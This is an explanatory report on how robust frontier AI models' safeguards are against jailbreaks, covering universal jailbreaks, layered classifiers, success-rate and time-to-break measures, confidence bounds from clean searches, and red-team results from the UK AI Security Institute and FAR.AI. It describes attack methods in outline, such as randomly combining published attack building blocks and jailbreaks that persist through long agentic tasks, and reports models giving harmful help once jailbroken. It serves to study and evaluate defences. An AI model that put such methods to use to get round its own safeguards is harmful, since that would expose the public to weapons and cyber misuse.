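# How much robustness against jailbreaks should be shown before more capable AI systems are deployed

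## What is a jailbreak, and what would "orders of magnitude more robustness" mean?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to large AI systems that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. They train these systems to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and they add further checks around them. Together, these protections are called safeguards, and robustness is their resistance to attack. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets past the safeguards, so that the system gives help it should have withheld. The attacker needs no access to the company's machines. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a few English sentences are typically enough. Researchers test robustness by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses.

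Jailbreaks exist because developers train the same model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Sweta Kumari, in *Explained*, locates the weakness in the gap between these two aims. Nobody has closed that gap. Xander Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, said that the team had broken every model it had tried. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that every finite set of guardrails can be defeated by some prompt, which suggests the gap cannot be closed.

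The proof is less alarming than it sounds because it gives no method for finding the prompt, and a prompt that nobody can find in practice does no harm. Vassilev himself sets the practical goal of making new exploits take more resources to find than attackers have. Robustness is therefore a matter of degree, and the question is how much of it a company should have to show before it releases a more capable system.

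There is little agreement on the answer, as a case from June 2026 showed. Three days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, the US government put export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for all users until the government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic complains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

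### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific request or behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable method that unblocks most of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. Davies compares it to a recipe that lets an attacker consistently get harmful and accurate information over the many exchanges a harmful project takes.

Whether a jailbreak can be reused matters because building a weapon raises many questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on a defence that Anthropic later deployed, sets out what a non-expert would need from a model to get significant help. The information has to be reliable, since a novice cannot check it. The model also has to answer the vast majority of the distinct questions the person needs help with, and its answers have to be detailed and specific. Someone who relies on narrow jailbreaks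 might have to find a new one for each of fifty questions, and may never learn which answers were wrong. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak only has to search once, and then in effect has a model without safeguards.

Testers define universal jailbreaks differently, however. Anthropic reserves its greatest concern for techniques that extract detailed and accurate information for the majority of questions in a domain. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to its release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades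 AI jailbreaks*, a method that works for only one target scores zero for scope on this scale, and a method must work across at least two unrelated kinds of cyber attack to score the maximum of three. A technique that works on 60% of the harmful requests in a domain could therefore be universal for Anthropic but not for FAR.AI, so different testers' counts of "universal jailbreaks" are not directly comparable.

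### Why biological, chemical and cyber misuse come first

Developers concentrate on a few domains rather than trying to make every refusal equally hard to break. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyber threats among the severe risks. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that every member firm's safety framework names advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

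*Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that a single successful biological or chemical attack could cause mass harm, which leaves a defender little room to learn from failures. A capable model might also enable attacks by people who have so far lacked the skill. Uplift is what an attacker can do with the unblocked model beyond what other available tools already allow. NTI's *Risky Business* describes two kinds that OpenAI has considered in biology: helping beginners make or use dangerous materials, and helping experts create, modify and deploy known threats more easily.

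Cyber misuse is harder to separate from legitimate use, because attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. Both need to find vulnerabilities in software, whether to exploit or fix them. Biology has some of this problem too. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) expects the same advances that could aid misuse to speed up drug discovery and improve vaccines.

Uplift also changes over time, even when the model does not. Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from December 2021, as an example in a draft scale for grading jailbreaks. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

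### The layers that a request meets

A request to a well-protected system has to get through several safeguards in turn. The first is account checks, which the company uses to decide who may use which model and with which restrictions. For example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

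An input classifier comes next. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. When one of Fable 5's classifiers blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

A request that gets through reaches the model, where the next defence is refusal training. The company has shown the model thousands of requests it should not answer, so that it learns to recognise similar ones. The Spokesman-Review notes that this method is only partly effective. An output classifier then checks the model's answer, which can be plainly dangerous even when the request looks innocent.

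After an exchange ends, Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks, and it removes users who persistently try, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. This monitoring is particularly useful against biological weapons. OpenAI's research, as NTI reports it, suggests that making one would take repeated questions over weeks or months, which gives the company time to notice.

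Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth, and its strength depends on whether the layers fail together. Suppose the input classifier, the refusal training and the output classifier each let through one hostile request in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one request in a thousand gets past all three, but if a single trick defeats them all, the figure stays at one in ten. An Anthropic spokesperson told the press that "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others", which is the intention, but only testing can establish whether it holds for a given attack. The outer layers don't help when a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can then run the model without classifiers or account checks and strip out the refusal training as well.

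### The claim, and who has made it

This report is about the claim that a developer should release a more capable system only after showing that its safeguards are many times harder to break, perhaps by one or more orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

The closest thing to a published number comes from Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (June 18, 2025), he said the company needed "near perfection" from systems that detect and prevent harmful use of models with dangerous biological knowledge. He said neither 99% nor "even one in 100,000 performance" would be enough.

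The natural reading is that both figures are miss rates. If so, 99% accuracy lets through one harmful use in a hundred, and one in 100,000 is a thousand times better, or three orders of magnitude. Heidecke was saying that even this would fall short. But he was speaking in an interview, and he did not specify what kind of attacker he had in mind or how many attempts the rate should cover. He also counted on human monitoring to catch what automated detection missed.

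Others say that more capable models need stronger protection, but not how much stronger. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, argues in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that alignment is improving, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes as models become more capable, and that models are still far from secure enough for high-stakes uses. FAR.AI's paper *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) likewise treats protection against severe misuse as more urgent the more capable models become. When Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its standard required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", but gave no measure of persistence. Vassilev does measure robustness, by the attacker's cost, but his threshold depends on how rich the attacker is.

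None of these statements makes a factor of ten or a hundred a condition of release. "Orders of magnitude" is better read as shorthand for a worry that many people in the field share than as a worked-out proposal, and it doesn't specify what should change by that factor.

### Ten times what?

One possible measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, that get a harmful answer. A tenfold improvement, say from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, may add little protection. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average. If each attempt costs *c*, the expected cost of a successful attack is *c*/*p*. With automated attempts at one cent each, the tenfold improvement raises that cost from one dollar to ten.

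The rate can also mislead about what the attacker gains. In a list of open research problems, Anthropic says the real concern is whether a jailbroken model's answers are useful enough to enable dangerous misuse, not whether it answers questions it would normally refuse.

Another candidate measure is the expected time or money that a given kind of attacker spends to find a working jailbreak. Davies counts it in hours. His team needed about ten minutes to break one model and over seven hours to break another released six months later, a roughly fortyfold rise. By this measure, developers have already increased robustness by more than one order of magnitude in half a year. The comparison slightly overstates the gain, because the team broke the earlier model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes included no real search. Davies himself calls hours a rough metric. Any such measure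 mainly reflects the first attacker's effort, because once a method circulates, the next attacker needs almost no time or money.

What people ultimately care about is expected harm. A simple way to write it is

*H* = *N* × *b* × *s* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of people who try to misuse the model in some period, *b* the share of them who get past the safeguards, *s* the chance that the help they receive leads to an attack they could not otherwise have carried out, and *D* the average damage of such an attack.

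Increasing the effort needed to find a jailbreak affects *b*, but how much depends on the attacker. If nearly all attackers give up after an hour, raising the time needed from ten minutes to seven hours stops nearly all of them, and harm can fall by a larger factor than the time rises. The same change will barely hinder a funded team with months to work. Harm can also fall while jailbreaks stay just as easy to find, if monitoring stops attackers in time. And harm can stay the same when one company improves its safeguards because, as FAR.AI warns, an attacker refused by one model can move to another.

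A more capable model may raise both *s* and *D*. If their product grows tenfold, a tenfold cut in *b* only keeps expected harm constant.

### What testers can show, and two kinds of "safety margin"

Nobody knows the true value of any of these quantities. Demonstrated robustness is the amount of robustness that tests support at a stated confidence. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak cost roughly $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, so FAR.AI could conclude only that the cost for those models was above $14,200.

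That figure is a lower bound, and it holds for a basic set of attacks built from publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI says that meeting its standard does not make a model secure. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini made the broader point that it is relatively easy to make a model look aligned, because it refuses the obvious question, while countless other ways of asking may still work. Requiring a tenfold gain is also a problem, because if FAR.AI had spent ten times as much on the same unsuccessful search, the demonstrated cost would have gone up about tenfold without any change to the models.

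The phrase "safety margin" also has two meanings in this debate. One comes from engineering, where it means the factor by which a structure's strength exceeds the load it has to bear. The equivalent here is the robustness margin, the factor by which demonstrated robustness exceeds the level required by a risk estimate. If analysts conclude that a certain attacker should need at least 100 hours to jailbreak a system, and tests indicate the attacker would need 300, the robustness margin is three.

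Anthropic uses "safety margin" for the classifier margin, a band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose so as to miss fewer harmful ones. The band gives users more false positives, harmless requests that the system blocks. Anthropic made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A wider band can make serious jailbreaks harder, because an attacker who gets only slightly past the classifier reaches requests of little use to him, but doubling the band does not necessarily double the effort needed to break the safeguards. Anthropic believes the bypass that Amazon reported stayed inside this band and exposed only routine defensive work, which several weaker models could also do. If so, the bypass left open how large Fable 5's robustness margin was against a serious attacker.

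## How is robustness measured, and what does a failed search for a jailbreak prove?

The simplest measure of robustness is the attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks. A judge, usually another AI system, decides whether each answer is harmful. Jailbreak researchers rely on this measure most because it is easy to produce and understand, but it is much harder to compare across studies.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tried to reproduce success rates from earlier papers and sometimes failed. One reason is that researchers define success differently. Some count any answer that isn't an outright refusal, some require a serious attempt at the request, and others count only answers that fulfil its harmful purpose. Some of the attacks are also several years old, and newer models may resist them better.

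An attack success rate can also be low because developers trained the model against the prompts used in the test. They can do this once researchers publish the prompts, and the score then improves whether or not the model has become harder to break in any other way. Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts secret for this reason.

### The drop from ordinary to attacked performance

An attack success rate includes harmful answers that the model would have given without the attack. MLCommons, a consortium that builds shared AI benchmarks, tries to isolate the attack's effect by testing each model with a plain harmful request and then with the same request rewritten as an attack. It calls the rise in the share of unsafe answers the Resilience Gap. In an earlier version of the benchmark, all 39 models tested did worse under attack than on ordinary safety tests.

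For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues ran a public set of about 12,000 harmful prompts on twelve models. They kept prompts that at least two models had answered unsafely, to ensure that each could draw out harmful content. Among these they favoured prompts that most models had handled safely, since an attack can only make a difference where a model would otherwise answer safely. Two reviewers then chose 24 prompts in each of eleven categories of harm, 264 in all. The team sent these to eight open-weight models, first unchanged and then rewritten using each of twelve known attacks. They dropped one attack from the results because the automated judge could not handle it properly. Every attack was a single message and was not adapted in response to the model's answers.

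Under attack, the average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. For the three smaller models, the share rose by about 21 points, while three of the five larger ones (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues cannot yet say why. Those three models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the judge may have failed to understand their answers.

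Success rates also varied widely by type of attack. The two most effective categories got unsafe answers 35.7% and 32.8% of the time, while several others got them between 12% and 15% of the time. An overall success rate therefore depends heavily on which attacks the testers include.

The attacks increased unsafe answers most in the categories where the models had been safest. The share of unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons, but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. Judged by the Resilience Gap, the models resisted attacks far better on sexual content than on violent crime, even though they gave slightly more unsafe answers about sexual content under attack. The rate under attack is therefore a better measure than the gap of what an attacker would get.

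These figures are only weak evidence about dangerous misuse. In most categories the judge marks an answer unsafe if it either gives actionable help or treats the harmful act as acceptable, so an answer about weapons can be marked unsafe without helping anyone build one. The samples are also small. Each category has 192 plain answers (24 prompts for each of eight models), and the 1.56% for violent crime is three of them. All eight models are open-weight, so the results do not cover the classifiers and account checks around the strongest commercial systems.

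The judge also makes errors. When Maple and colleagues compared it with human labels, it rated 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe. It must have raised fewer false alarms in the main test, because a judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers would report at least that share as unsafe even for a model that never misbehaved, and the benchmark's totals are far lower. Its actual error rate in the main test is unknown. Maple and colleagues consider the results stable enough to grade models against one another, but warn against reading the percentages as precise.

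### Time and money to the first jailbreak

A serious attacker keeps trying new approaches, so some testers record how much time or money it takes to find a first universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute counts expert hours, and FAR.AI counts dollars. Both measures reflect a real attacker's limits better than a test with a fixed list of attacks does.

Counting the hours spent searching for a jailbreak does not account for the testers' skill. An hour from a specialist who has broken ten similar systems is worth more than an hour from a beginner. The count also leaves out the computing used in an automated search. A dollar figure can include the computing, but it changes with prices. If the price of computing halves, an automated attack costs about half as much and the model appears half as robust, even though the model has not changed. Neither measure includes the years of published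 research that the testers draw on.

A single search also gives little information about the average time needed to find a jailbreak. Suppose teams find jailbreaks at a constant rate, so that search times follow an exponential distribution. If one team finds a jailbreak after ten hours, the 95% confidence interval for the mean search time runs from about 2.7 hours to 395 hours. If ten independent teams each found one, the interval would narrow to between about 0.6 and 2.1 times their average search time.

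Comparisons between models are even less certain. If each model is searched once and the second search takes forty times as long, the true ratio of their average search times could be anything from just over 1 to about 1,560. The fortyfold rise that Davies reported may well be real, but its size remains unknown if each of his figures comes from one search.

### A low success rate and many attempts

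Even a very low success rate may give little protection, because an attacker can try again. Suppose again that attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *N* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli use the same formula for the chance that a program fails at least once in *N* inputs.

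An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts with a 0.1% success rate per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the success rate is 0.01%, the chance falls to 9.5%. This tenfold cut helps a great deal against someone who stops at 1,000 attempts, but someone who makes 10,000 still has a 63% chance.

The expected cost of a break is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, *p*, so the price of an attempt matters as much as the success rate. At a rate of 0.01%, an attacker needs 10,000 attempts on average. Those attempts cost $100 if a program makes them for a cent each, and $200,000 if each one takes $20 of a person's time. A company can therefore raise the cost of a break by making attempts fail more often or by making them more expensive, for instance by closing attackers' accounts. Some attackers will need fewer attempts than the average, and half would get through within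 about 6,900.

The formula assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed, but real prompts differ. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives each prompt its own probability, so the chance of at least one success becomes 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). An average success rate hides these differences. A rate of 0.1% may mean that every prompt works one time in a thousand, or that one prompt in a thousand works every time and the rest never work. An attacker who finds the working prompt in the second case can reuse it, whereas in the first case he has to start again after each harmful answer.

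### What a clean search supports

When testers find no jailbreak, they can still calculate an upper limit on the true success rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit at 95% confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n* this is very nearly 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Medical researchers use it when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact version for small trials.

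The table below applies the rule to jailbreaks. The last column gives the chance that an attacker with 1,000 attempts succeeds at least once if the true success rate equals the bound.

| Clean attempts | Success rate is below (95% confidence) | Attacker's chance in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million | 0.1% |

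In the first row, testers have made 1,000 attempts without success, yet the next person to make 1,000 might have a 95% chance of succeeding. This is possible because a model that is jailbroken in 95% of such searches withstands the other 5%, and the testers' search may have been one of those. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker's chance of success is below 1%, testers need about 300 times as many failed attempts, with no successes, as the attacker will make.

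The bound is the highest rate consistent with the test result, and the true rate may be much lower, or zero. But it is easy to claim too much from a clean record. MLCommons awards its top grade, "Excellent", to a system with at most 0.1% unsafe answers. A model that answered all 264 plain requests safely would earn that grade, but its record would only show that its rate of unsafe answers is below about 1.1%.

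The same reasoning applies to time. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant rate, 1,000 hours of testing without finding one puts that rate below about three per 1,000 hours. This supports a mean time to find a jailbreak of more than about 334 hours of comparable effort, a third of the time the testers spent. To claim a mean of more than 1,000 hours, a company needs about 3,000 hours of testing in which no jailbreak is found.

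The amount of testing needed grows in proportion to the target. To show 100 hours of robustness, a company needs about 300 hours of testing in which no jailbreak is found, which a small team can supply in a few weeks. Showing 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 such hours, or roughly fifteen years of work for one person.

The quality of the search matters as much as its length. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. For red-teaming, the equivalent question is whether the testers would have recognised a serious jailbreak. A tester without the right training cannot tell whether a long technical answer about a pathogen is dangerous or useless.

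### How attackers break the assumptions

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, that the success rate stays constant, and that testers try the same things as attackers. None of these assumptions is safe when people are trying to break a system.

Attackers learn from their failures. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 0.01% chance of working, and the chance climbs steadily to 1% by the thousandth. The chance that at least one of the thousand attempts works is then over 99%, compared with 9.5% if the chance stayed at 0.01% throughout. A test with fixed prompts misses this improvement because its prompts don't change in response to the model's answers.

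Attackers also share the jailbreaks they find. If ten people each make 1,000 attempts at a 0.01% success rate, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them succeeds. On average, about one of the ten ends up with a working jailbreak if they don't share, and more than six do if they share. The relevant *N* is then the total number of attempts by everyone who shares methods, which no developer knows.

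The hardest assumption to check is that testers resemble attackers. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that the same ordinary program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one setting from tests in another. A jailbreak success rate likewise depends on both the model and the attacker. If testers succeed on 0.01% of attempts, an attacker who is a hundred times better succeeds on 1% and will almost certainly get through at least once in 1,000 attempts.

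Testing can also exaggerate the danger. Many would-be attackers are probably less skilled than professional testers, and a developer may notice an attacker and close his account long before his thousandth attempt. Attempts that repeat one idea with small changes are also not independent, so if the idea is bad, a thousand versions of it may achieve little more than one. This makes an attacker's search less effective than the formula suggests, but it also means that a tester's thousand failed attempts may provide only as much evidence of robustness as a far smaller number of independent ones.

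### What reliability engineers concluded

Engineers faced a version of this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. The best-known requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini defended the figure as reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over thirty years. But they were troubled that nobody could check whether a system met the requirement.

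Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. Testers running a single copy would wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. They concluded that testing cannot establish reliability at this level.

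Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a different argument. They asked what someone should believe about a program if they know only that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failure. On their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). The chance that it lasts another *t*₀ hours is therefore 50%, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours without failure must first watch it run for a billion hours without failure.

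If testers search for 1,000 hours without finding a jailbreak, Littlewood and Strigini's formula implies that an observer with no prior knowledge should accept a 50% chance that the next 1,000 comparable hours will produce one, and a 9% chance that the next 100 will. The rule of three gives a more cautious figure of 334 hours from the same test, which is the lowest mean time to find a jailbreak that the evidence has not ruled out.

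A developer's record is another possible source of evidence. If a method has produced a good enough system *n* times out of *n*, and the observer started with no opinion about the method, the expected chance that it works next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successes, that chance is 6/7, so the chance of failure is still one in seven. This calculation assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, but a more capable AI model may not. The developer also may never have learned whether its earlier safeguards were as strong as it believed.

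Finding and repairing faults helps less and less over time. In one command and control system, the total time on test rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them brings smaller gains. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures before they can trust it. Red teams that find and patch jailbreaks should probably expect the same pattern. Each patch changes the safeguards, so earlier hours of testing without a jailbreak are weaker evidence about the patched version.

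Having several programs vote on each output can improve reliability much less than it would if they failed independently. If three separately written programs each failed independently on one input in a million, a majority would fail together on only about three in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli point to an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would allow. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat another.

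Layered safeguards raise the same difficulty, except that an attacker searches for inputs that defeat every layer. Testers would have to measure how often the layers fail together, which is very hard when joint failures are rare. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, joint failures happen a thousand times as often as they would if failures were independent, and testers would probably still see none in a century of testing.

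Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their basic message still valid but objected to readers taking a fixed numerical limit from the earlier paper. They wrote that how much anyone can show depends on the claim, the confidence required and the evidence available. Cheap computing had made very large simulated tests possible, and the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the checking of results could be trusted.

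At one cent each, three million automated attempts cost $30,000, so a developer could afford to show, if none succeeded, that one fixed kind of attack works less than once in a million attempts. But if the judge that grades the answers systematically mistakes some harmful ones for safe, those successful attacks will go uncounted however long the search runs. And if the judge wrongly flags even one safe answer in a thousand, people will have about 3,000 answers to check by hand.

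Some engineers responded by relying less on the software. Under UK guidelines for nuclear plants, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. When no one can demonstrate that a system meets a requirement, Littlewood and Strigini saw three options, which were not deploying the system, deploying it with limited confidence, or openly accepting a weaker requirement as a political decision about risk.

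Flight software does not face attackers searching for its faults, so realistic tests predict its failure rate better than they predict an AI safeguard's failure rate under attack. But a safeguard may not need to be nearly as reliable as an aircraft, and ordinary testing is enough to show that it meets a modest target. The engineers' results are mainly evidence against the idea that a company could demonstrate reliability several orders of magnitude higher just by testing for longer.

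### Forecasting from small samples

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried to use a small test to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. A prompt that fails once may still work one time in a thousand, so they estimated the probability that each prompt would produce the harmful answer on a given attempt. The highest probability in a sample tends to rise in a regular way as the sample grows, so they used the most dangerous prompts in the small sample to make the prediction.

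The researchers turn each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotting each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high. Extending the line gives the score that only one prompt in 100,000 would reach, even if the test contained only 1,000 prompts.

To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 requests to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their tests of the worst request, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error in those tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of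 about fifty, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so a large relative error could still be a small absolute one. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error.

Such a forecast is more informative than a count of failures, but it is too imprecise to measure safety margins. A forecast that is usually right to within a factor of ten cannot confirm that a new safeguard is ten times better than the old one.

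The measurements were also indirect. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a telling keyword, because this took much less computation than generating and judging full answers. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku used repeated answers but still checked them by keyword. In that experiment, the forecasts were correct 75% of the time about when the best request would work in more than half of attempts.

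The larger limitation is that the extra requests all came from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study attackers who adapt. Their largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude. They think the method could reach billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, but they have not tested this. Butler and Finelli warn that a model accurate for moderately rare failures may be wrong for very rare ones.

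A developer can therefore trust a forecast of failure more than a forecast of safety. If the line predicts that one request in 50,000 will usually get a harmful answer, attackers can expect to succeed by sending more requests of the same kind. A forecast of safety applies only to attackers who keep writing the kind of request that has already failed.

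## How robust are today's leading models, and does capability bring robustness?

Most of the independent figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which measures the effort an attack takes in expert hours, and FAR.AI, which measures it in dollars. Their 2026 results on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to conflict. AISI's experts reportedly jailbroke the model in every round of testing before its launch, but FAR.AI's later attacks all failed.

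### What AISI's experts found

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of work on more than 30 leading systems. The testers found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they attacked. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The time the experts needed did increase, from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, or about 1.6 orders of magnitude. Davies reported these figures from tests on biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended domains. The experts had to invent a new attack for the second system, but it worked about as well as the public attack had on the first. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer, and warns that a model's compliance does not show whether a novice could use the answers.

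The same team found differences nearly as large within a single model. Davies said that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, a thirtyfold difference. Across different developers' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. According to the summary of his talk, models with published weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

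AISI gives two reasons for the gap between kinds of request. Developers build some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, for only one category of misuse. A category with few harmless uses is also easier to defend without hindering ordinary users. Even within a category, coverage could be uneven, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. A figure such as seven hours therefore applies only to one kind of request on one product, and jailbreaking the same product for another kind may take ten minutes.

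AISI's more recent results concern cyber misuse. In spring 2026 its researchers developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, The Decoder reported. Penligent, a security vendor, writes in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 records universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of AISI's testing before launch, some of which took only hours to develop. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used software tools, apparently without making the model less capable. OpenAI says it reproduced the specific attacks and took measures against them.

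The most worrying part is that the jailbreaks lasted through long tasks. OpenAI explains in the system card that it concentrates on universal jailbreaks because serious help with a cyber attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. A method that gets past the safeguards in 90% of exchanges, independently each time, would get through 100 in a row only about once in 38,000 tries. Real attackers can often retry a blocked step, so their odds are better than that, but each interruption still takes time and could lose them their account. A jailbreak that works for the whole task lets them avoid these interruptions.

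### FAR.AI's test of four models

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for technical content with little legitimate use, however the request is worded, and two outside experts rated each of these. The other half openly state a harmful aim.

The attacks came from 67 building blocks, most of which FAR.AI adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. A program randomly combined the blocks into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The red-teamer chose blocks that tend to work in general and did not tune them to any model or domain.

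Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI eliminated weak attacks in stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests in a domain and kept those that got harmful answers to at least four. It then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half. Finally, it ran the attacks that were left on all 72 requests in the domain, and counted an attack as universal for that model and domain if it succeeded on at least 54 (75%). The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one domain.

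| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

Against Grok 4.5, more than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with about one in sixteen of the random ones, so a little experience raised the share more than tenfold. But the expert found the same weaknesses as the random search. Across the ten combinations of domain and weak model, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, so random search was a good guide to where an expert would do well.

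FAR.AI also tested the predecessors of three of these models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack too, which suggests that Anthropic's and OpenAI's results were not due to luck with a single release.

Neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak in biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, wrongly claims that a $58 attack on Grok worked in every domain.

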